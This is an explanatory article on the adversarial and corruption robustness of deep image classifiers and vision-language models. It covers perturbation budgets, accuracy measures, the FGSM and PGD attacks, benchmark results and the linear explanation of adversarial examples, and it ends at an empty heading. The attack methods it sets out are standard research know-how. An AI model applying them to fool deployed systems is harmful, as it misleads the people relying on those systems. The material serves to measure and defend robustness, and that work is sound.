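# How deep networks lose accuracy when their inputs are perturbed, and how training can immunise them

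## What generalisation, input perturbation and immunisation mean

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers used in that arithmetic, until the outputs match a collection of examples. Such networks recognise objects, transcribe speech and filter spam. Many networks that label nearly every picture in a test correctly can mislabel the same pictures after a change that a person would barely notice, such as added grain, a slight blur, or a faint pattern computed to cause the mistake. Researchers study this weakness under the name of robustness and have developed training methods that reduce it. Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification, where the quantities are easiest to define.

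### Classifiers, loss and standard training

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns each input $x$ one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs common in robustness research, has ten labels, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network computes a score for each label, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the label with the highest score.

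The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the output is for an input $x$ with correct label $y$ when the network has weights $\theta$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training uses the loss rather than accuracy because the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights, while accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

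Standard training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

The procedure takes a small batch of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch. Statisticians use the term empirical risk minimisation for minimising the average loss over the training examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) modifies this method because the average includes only unperturbed examples. A network can reach a very low average loss and still behave erratically a short distance away from every example.

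Differentiating the loss with respect to the input instead, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, which has one entry for each colour value in the picture. If the entries for two colour values are 0.5 and −2, raising the first value by 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the loss, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.02. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plot these gradients as pictures to show which parts of an image affect the loss most strongly. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the input gradient with little computation, using the same algorithm as training (backpropagation), so both attackers and defenders can use it.

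### Generalisation in the ordinary sense

Low loss on the training examples is a means to doing well on new ones. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with two invented students. Ellie memorises the answers to old exam questions, while Irene, who has a poor memory, picks up the patterns behind them. On an exam of old questions, Ellie scores 100% and Irene 90%. On new questions, Irene may still score 90%, while Ellie may have no idea what to write.

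Generalisation ordinarily means accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Developers usually measure it by collecting one large set of examples and holding part of it back for testing. This can reveal that a network has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a pattern that holds throughout the collection and fails elsewhere. If every photograph in the collection is sharp, a good test score gives no information about accuracy on blurred ones.

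The idea of a "same source" is open to argument. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, points out that all data outside the training set are new to the classifier, so any border between familiar and unfamiliar data is partly arbitrary. Distance between images is also a poor guide to difficulty. Two views of one object may share few pixel values and still be easy to label, while a maliciously altered copy that is almost identical to the original may be very hard. Spratling prefers to sort the test data for known classes by origin: clean images from the standard test set, corrupt images that imitate poor viewing conditions, and adversarial images deliberately altered to cause errors. This is more practical because a tester always knows which kind of data they are using.

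### Perturbation sets and budgets

An input perturbation is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. The correct answer is the one a competent person would give, whatever the network outputs. Fog over a photograph of a ship is a perturbation as long as a person can still make out the ship. Adding strokes that turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 is not a perturbation, because it changes the correct answer. In text, misspelling an adjective in a film review is normally a perturbation, but deleting the word "not" normally isn't.

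Before anyone can measure robustness or train for it, they have to state which changes count. The perturbation set, written $\Delta$, is that list. For images the most common choice is to allow any change $\delta$ to the input, of whatever pattern, up to a size limit $\varepsilon$, the budget:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for the size of a change $\delta$, which is usually measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute entry, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, so a limit on it caps the change to each colour value separately, however many values change. The ℓ2 size is the ordinary geometric length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so a limit on it caps the total change, and a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others.

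The standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide it by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. This budget therefore lets every colour value of every pixel move up or down by as much as 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, independently of the others. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, since the result must still be a valid image.

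*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, pairs this ℓ∞ limit with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same pictures. The ℓ2 budget allows a single colour value to change by 127 levels if nothing else changes, or all 3,072 values to change by about 2.3 levels each. Each limit permits changes that the other rules out, since a 127-level change to one value breaks the ℓ∞ limit, while a shift of 8 levels in every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

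*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies very small budgets by the precision of the image. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. This argument does not justify a budget of 8/255, which is eight times that precision and rests instead on a judgement about human vision. Croce and colleagues take their thresholds from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Researchers also keep to the conventional budgets because results at different budgets are not comparable. *VanillaBench* (2026), a recent comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, still uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

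A size limit only roughly captures whether two images look the same. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes many colour values by far more than 8 levels, though a viewer notices nothing. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes within such a limit necessary but not sufficient, and Tsipras and colleagues say the right set of allowed changes depends on the application. Text is made of discrete words, so it has no natural counterpart to 8/255, and whoever defines the set has to check that the changes preserve the meaning.

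### Three accuracies

With a source of data $\mathcal{D}$ and a perturbation set in place, three different questions about one classifier have three different formulas. Clean accuracy is the plain average, the probability of a correct answer on an unaltered example:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Corruption accuracy adds a second average, over a collection $C$ of alterations $c$ that take no account of the network:

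$$A_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(c(x))=y\big]\Big]$$

This definition comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Ideally the alterations in $C$ would appear as often as they do in the world, but in practice testers use a fixed set. Hendrycks and Dietterich's set has 15 types, from sensor noise and motion blur to frost and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The RobustBench ranking averages over types and severities, so frost counts as much as JPEG compression, even for a camera that is rarely exposed to frost.

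Robust accuracy replaces the average over alterations with the worst case. An example counts as correct only if the answer is right for every change in the set:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big]$$

The position of "for all" matters. In a toy case, each of four test photographs can be left alone or changed in one of three ways, A, B or C.

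| Photograph | Unaltered | Change A | Change B | Change C | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | no |

Clean accuracy is 100%, and the average over the three changes is 75%. Robust accuracy is 25%, because an adversary may pick a different change for each photograph and only the first photograph survives all three. Hendrycks and Dietterich's worst-case formula instead puts the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, their formula makes the adversary choose one change for all photographs, which gives 75% in the toy case. Croce and colleagues define the version with a separate choice for each input, which is much stricter.

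Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the set of allowed perturbations includes leaving the input unchanged. Corruption accuracy can be higher or lower than either. Heavy fog changes a picture by far more than 8 levels per colour value, so the corruption and robustness tests cover different changes, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other.

The first two accuracies are easy to estimate on a test set, but the third is not. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with no very dark or very bright values, the ℓ∞ set at 8/255 contains $17^{3072}$ different stored images, a number with 3,780 digits, and determining exactly whether any of them causes an error is intractable in general. Testers therefore run an attack, an algorithm that searches the set for a change that produces an error, usually guided by the input gradient. If the attack finds one, the photograph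 counts as a failure. A harmful change may exist even when the attack finds none, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Proof methods give a lower limit by establishing for some inputs that no change in the set alters the answer. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and proven in this way is the certified accuracy, which is often well below the true robust accuracy.

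Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure how often a network gives an altered picture the same answer as the original, a measure that requires no correct labels. This stability is desirable, but it does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable.

### Two senses of immunisation

Immunisation means any change to training meant to keep a network accurate when its inputs are perturbed. The term covers mild measures, such as adding noisy copies of inputs to the training data, and severe ones, such as training on new attacks that a program generates at every step. It does not cover filters that clean up images before they reach an unchanged network. In papers on robustness, "defences" and "robust training" are more common terms.

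The word "immunise" was used earlier in robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with decisions under uncertain data. For example, a feed producer may have to guarantee a minimum of protein while the protein content of each grain delivery varies within known limits. A recipe based on the average delivery fails whenever a poor one arrives. An immunised recipe meets the minimum for every delivery within the limits, and the aim is to find the cheapest such recipe. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, give this as the most frequent meaning: a solution is "immunized" if it satisfies the constraints for all data in the uncertainty set. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) also uses the word for the alternative approach, in which the data follow a known distribution and rare failures are acceptable, and describes the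 solution there as immunised "in some probabilistic sense".

Networks closely parallel this example, with the weights in place of the recipe and the perturbation set in place of the limits on the grain. Mądry and colleagues draw the connection themselves when they minimise the worst loss within the set instead of the loss at the original input. In both cases, the protection extends only as far as the set does. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list among the assumptions of their field that the decision-maker answers for the consequences only when the actual data lie inside the set. The protection is weaker for networks, because an immunised recipe works for every permitted delivery, whereas an immunised network typically withstands the permitted changes on some inputs and fails on others. Its protection is therefore measured as a percentage of inputs.

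When developers publish a network's weights, anyone can continue the training on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. The newer phrase "model immunisation" refers to protection against harmful fine-tuning. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines an immunised model by three conditions: fine-tuning it on a designated harmful task is harder than it would otherwise be, fine-tuning it on other tasks is no harder, and it still does its original job well. Here the attacker changes the weights, whereas input perturbation changes only the inputs, so a model could be protected against one and not the other. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current immunisation methods are unreliable against attackers who depart from the procedure the developer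 anticipated.

### A short history

In the early 1990s researchers were already training small neural networks on inputs with added random noise, mainly hoping to improve ordinary generalisation. Research on deliberate attacks developed separately. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, dispute the common belief that the subject began with deep networks. Deep networks did make it famous. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for tiny changes that make an image classifier err and named the results "adversarial examples". In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that needs only one input gradient per example, which made it practical to generate adversarial examples continually during training. In 2017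 Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defence as two parts of a single optimisation problem and trained against a stronger attack that takes many small steps.

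## Measuring how far an unprotected image classifier falls

A tester can run four increasingly harsh tests on a classifier that has had only standard training: clean accuracy, corruption accuracy, how often its prediction changes between nearly identical pictures, and robust accuracy. The first three need only the network's predictions. Measuring robust accuracy usually requires the weights too, because the search for the worst change follows the input gradient.

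The tester should measure clean accuracy first, because every later figure is a loss relative to it. They should also use the same photographs throughout and save the network's answer to each one. If a network labels 76% of the clean photographs correctly and 70% of the foggy ones, it has lost 6 points, but those totals don't show which photographs went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

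### Common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by corrupting ImageNet's validation images. The 15 corruption types fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which appears in low light, shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and altered brightness, and the digital group has altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every image. A network tested on ImageNet-C should not have been trained on any of these corruptions.

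Raw error rates are hard to compare across types, because fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of photographs that network $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

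The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It is a ratio to AlexNet's errors, so an mCE of 75 does not mean that the network gets 75% of the pictures wrong. A second measure first subtracts each network's clean error, which leaves only the errors that the damage added:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

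An invented network shows how far the two can differ. Its errors under one corruption, next to AlexNet's, are as follows.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 24% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The five corrupted errors add up to 250 for the new network and 380 for AlexNet, so the corruption error is 250/380, or 66%. Subtracting the clean error from each corrupted error reduces the sums to 130 and 162.5, which gives a relative corruption error of 80%. The new network makes about a third fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but it already made 45% fewer on clean ones. Corruption lowers its accuracy by 26 points on average, against 32.5 for AlexNet, and most of its lead on corrupted pictures comes from its lower clean error.

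The relative measure also has a weakness, because it makes networks with low clean accuracy look more robust than they are. A classifier with a clean error of 90% can lose at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, however sensitive it is to perturbations.

In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network at the time, had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. Its clean error was 45% lower than AlexNet's, but its errors on corrupted images were only about 23% lower. Many later networks had a worse relative score than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy, and that robustness itself had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

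### Stability across nearly identical pictures

ImageNet-C changes pictures visibly. A companion set, ImageNet-P, changes them so little that a viewer might miss it, and does so repeatedly. From each photograph Hendrycks and Dietterich generate a short sequence of frames in which the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, for example, or slowly rotates, tilts, brightens or changes scale. The flip probability is the share of adjacent frames on which the network's top answer changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each,

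$$\mathrm{FP}^f = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big) \ne f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. In the noise sequences, where one frame does not develop out of the last, each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame instead.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between adjacent frames of the scaling sequences 15.6% of the time. At that rate its answer would change about three times in a clip with 20 such steps, although the object stays the same and hardly seems to move. The test also ranks networks differently from ImageNet-C, so a tester who runs only one of the two can pick the wrong network. The older VGG networks did worse than ResNets on corrupted pictures but were sometimes just as stable or more so. Batch normalisation, which rescales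 the signals inside a network during training, made one VGG network better on corrupted pictures but less stable.

### Searching for the worst change

None of the changes so far takes any account of the network under test. An attack does, and the simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-gradient method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The attacker calculates the input gradient for the photograph and its correct label, discards the size of each entry, keeps its sign, and moves every colour value by the full budget in that direction:

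$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM clips any value that falls outside the valid range to the nearest edge. It needs only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately. If the loss were linear in the input, the best attack would move every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, however slight that value's effect. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, FGSM raises a colour value with a gradient entry of 0.5 by 8 levels and lowers one with an entry of −2 by 8 levels. The predicted rise in loss from these two of the 3,072 values is 0.031 × (0.5 + 2), or about 0.08.

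The loss of a deep network curves, though, so the direction that was best at the original picture may be a poor one 8 levels away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and calculating a new gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

In Mądry and colleagues' version the procedure runs like this.

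1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation set, so that each colour value begins somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of its original.
2. Calculate the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and check whether the network now errs.
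6. If there is computing time left, restart from other random points, and count the photograph as a failure if any run succeeds.

Suppose a red value of 120 may move anywhere from 112 to 128, in steps of 2 levels. It starts at a random value, say 125, and moves to 127 on the first step. The second step would take it to 129, so it stops at 128. If the gradient has then changed sign, the third step takes it back to 126. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. For their hardest test on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range more than twice.

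PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that attacks using only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. This is a good reason to use PGD as a first serious test, but not as the only one, and testers now commonly follow it with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks.

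Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with no protection, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. When they attacked both with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell drastically.

| Test | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The wider network had higher clean accuracy and kept slightly more of it under attack, but it still classified fewer than 4% of images correctly under PGD. It classified almost a third correctly under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers use a far larger budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale. There, FGSM alone cut a standardly trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

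### Corruptions and today's pretrained networks

These networks were small and trained on at most about a million labelled pictures. Many image systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very big general collection. Greater scale has reduced the accuracy lost to alterations that aren't tailored to the network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 image networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They used six kinds of alteration, including ImageNet-C, random colour shifts and overlaid geometric masks, and measured the share of initially correct answers that each turned wrong. ResNet-50 lost nearly half of its correct answers. The largest version of DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on 142 million unlabelled pictures, lost 10.3%.

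Across the 36 networks, a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters (weights) with one 13.4 points lower. Larger networks are usually trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, the benefit of size stayed at about 12.5 points and the benefit of data shrank to about 0.5. The quality of the images may matter more than their number. DINOv2 was trained on a carefully selected set, and two networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close to its performance but did not match it. These are all correlations among existing models, not results from a controlled experiment.

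The remaining losses under everyday edits are moderate on average. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and two of DINOv2. They applied nine common edits, each at five evenly spaced settings from a realistic range. To measure accuracy, they used the best model of each family. CLIP classified ImageNet pictures without further training, by choosing the label whose text lay closest to the picture in its internal representation, while DINOv2 had one extra layer trained on top.

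| Edit | CLIP ViT-L/14 (68.4% clean) | Loss in points | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 (86.6% clean) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 67.3% | 1.1 | 86.4% | 0.2 |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 2.1 | 85.7% | 0.9 |
| Fog | 66.0% | 2.4 | 86.1% | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 2.4 | 85.7% | 0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 3.3 | 84.6% | 2.0 |
| Elastic blur | 63.5% | 4.9 | 85.0% | 1.6 |
| Frost | 61.4% | 7.0 | 83.6% | 3.0 |
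| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 8.3 | 82.2% | 4.4 |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 9.4 | 82.9% | 3.7 |

DINOv2 lost less accuracy on every edit, but the two columns differ in model, size and classification method, so the table doesn't show which of these made the difference. On Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each network's internal representation of a picture moves as the edits vary. They used the radius of the smallest ball that contains the representations of all the edited copies, where 0 means that the representations are identical. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. Larger models moved more than smaller ones within the CLIP family, with a few exceptions, but the larger model moved less within DINOv2. This fits poorly with the neat relation between size and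 failure rate in Zimmerli and colleagues' data, although the two measures differ, since a picture can still be classified correctly when its representation moves further. The results do suggest that the benefit of size depends on how a developer pretrains the model, and that a buyer shouldn't take it for granted within any one family.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, show a different pattern. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models with freely available weights under 133 settings, made up of 42 alterations at three strengths each and 7 on/off changes such as inverting the colours. The nine models in the main results scored between 85% and 91% with clean images on MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture. Each model's accuracy fell by an average of only about 2 to 3.5 points across the 133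 settings, but the worst single setting lowered it by 26 to 34 points.

How bad a picture looked to a person did not reliably predict how much accuracy the models lost. A mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. The largest losses came from enlarging the picture by resampling and from elastic distortion. Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these changes scramble the small square patches into which such models divide a picture, while darkening leaves the patches intact. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, though some of the loss from flips may be legitimate, since a flip can change the correct answer to a question about where something is. Models with more parameters were not consistently more robust. In the Qwen family, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter models each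 lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so in 5.3%.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested how well synthetic damage stands in for real conditions. They ran 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on 18 corrupted versions of each, made from nine corruption types at two severities. A camera had also rephotographed the same images from a screen under 54 conditions and from a print under 162. For each classifier, they took the photographs it labelled correctly when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct label across the 18 corrupted versions.

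On the 500 photographs kept for this evaluation, the riskiest 20% by this ranking contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% of those under mild print recapture. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%. So an easy-to-run synthetic test helps predict which real pictures will fail. Mild conditions are those in which the classifiers still averaged at least 40% accuracy. In extreme conditions, where they averaged below 20%, the ranking was close to useless for prints. Pretrained networks clearly still lose a non-negligible amount of accuracy when real cameras recapture the pictures.

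### Chosen changes against the same networks

Scale has helped far less against attacks that search for the worst change to an input. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested no attack that uses gradients, so its trends cannot be carried over to PGD. Where researchers have run PGD on unprotected pretrained networks, accuracy still collapses. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.00% on photographs of flowers (from 65.43%), cars (from 52.07%) and aircraft (from 20.07%). Fog lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by a couple of points, but training on 400 million pairs gave it no measurable resistance to PGD on these datasets.

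Vision-language models are also vulnerable to perturbed images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD attacks on the image inputs of two open models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Both models lost accuracy at question answering under perturbation budgets of up to 16/255, but by clearly different amounts, and the model with the better standard score was not necessarily more robust.

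### Where the measurement misleads

Average accuracy can hide a severe failure on one type of corruption. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a plain CLIP model averages 25.7% accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, but scores 55.0% under altered brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. The average is about twice the Gaussian noise figure, which is the one that matters for a camera that works at night. The vision-language results above follow the same pattern, with a small mean loss and a worst-case loss ten or more times larger. A tester should report the worst type and severity beside the mean, and weight the mean by the conditions the system will meet.

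The drop in accuracy also doesn't count changes that cancel out. Wei and colleagues sort each pair of answers, on the clean picture and its altered copy, into five groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, and two different wrong answers. The drop in accuracy equals the share in the second group minus the share in the third. If 60 photographs in 1,000 go from right to wrong, 40 go from wrong to right and 50 swap one wrong answer for another, accuracy falls by 2 points while 15% of the answers change. Zimmerli and colleagues compared the share of correct answers lost with an estimate based only on the two accuracies. Over 684 combinations of model and alteration, the estimate was too low by 3.1 points on average. To count these changes, the tester needs the saved answer for each photograph.

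Some tests barely depend on the picture. Saxena and colleagues also ran their models with no image at all, and the models scored between 38% and 45% on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, removing the picture lowered scores by only about 12 points on average, and one model did slightly better on damaged pictures than on clean ones. A small loss on such a test is due to the questions and doesn't show that a model will be robust in use.

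Small samples are equally uninformative. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 0.5-billion-parameter model had both answered correctly, and each model's accuracy fell by 3 points. Three errors per model are too few to show that the two are equally robust, as Erol's significance test confirms.

Testers usually go wrong by stopping an attack too early. The clearest example is the gap between FGSM and PGD on the unprotected CIFAR-10 networks. The gap persists on protected networks, where testers are more tempted to stop early. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Restarts also affect the measured accuracy. Testers should increase the number of steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling, and report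 both numbers with the result.

Finally, the network may have seen the test corruptions in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on them and asked researchers who did so to disclose it. Pretraining on web images unintentionally exposes networks to similar corruptions, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a public collection of web images that many developers train on. They then built six deliberately odd distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines and stickers pasted over the object, and tested 58 models on them. The scores were lower and more widely spread than on ImageNet-C, where they had clustered near the top.

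Exposure does not explain all the progress, however, because some of the gain from pretraining carries over to distortions that the network has probably never been trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people on the new distortions in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best of these people overall, although people still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

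The same study measured how much training on the distortions used in the test can inflate a score. The researchers trained one large pretrained network further on pictures with exactly the six test distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

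## Why small chosen changes harm a network more than random noise

Much of the gap between random noise and PGD already appears in a single linear unit, the simplest component of a network.

### How tiny changes add up

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, $w^\top x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose its input is a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 colour values, and its weights have mixed signs but equal size, scaled so that the weight vector has length 1. Each weight is then about +0.018 or −0.018. An attacker who can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, raises every input that has a positive weight by the full amount and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.00057 to the output, but all 3,072 changes push it in the same direction and together add 1.74.

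Random noise of the same size moves each input value up or down at random, so about half of the moves raise the output, half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The sum of $n$ equal terms is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term when their signs are random, and $n$ times when their signs agree. The noise therefore moves the output by about 0.03, and the chosen change moves it $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as far. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the ratio is 388.

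If the signs of the weights are random, a picture whose values lie around the middle of the 0 to 1 scale gives an output of roughly 0.5, positive or negative. A shift of 1.74 reverses the sign of the output for almost any such picture, while a shift of 0.03 rarely does.

The chosen change shifts a unit's weighted sum by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and the random one shifts it by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The ratio between these shifts is smaller when the weights differ in size. For example, if a unit uses only 30 of its inputs, the chosen change shifts its sum at most about 5.5 times as far as the random one.

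Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this accumulation as the main cause of adversarial examples, at a time when others blamed extreme non-linearity or overfitting. They pointed out that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The ReLU, for example, passes positive signals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a single linear unit trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with the MNIST budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, FGSM is the strongest possible attack within that budget.

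*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the step from a single linear unit to a deep network. A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces joined at creases. The paper found many more creases along the line from a picture to its FGSM copy than along a random line, which contradicts the assumption that both pictures lie on one linear piece. But a count of creases does not measure how sharply the slope changes at each one, and a line with a hundred slight bends can still be nearly straight. Attack results are more informative. On Mądry and colleagues' wide unprotected network, the single straight step of FGSM caused about two-thirds as many errors as PGD did, so a linear approximation was accurate enough to account for most of the damage.

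### From errors under noise to the nearest error

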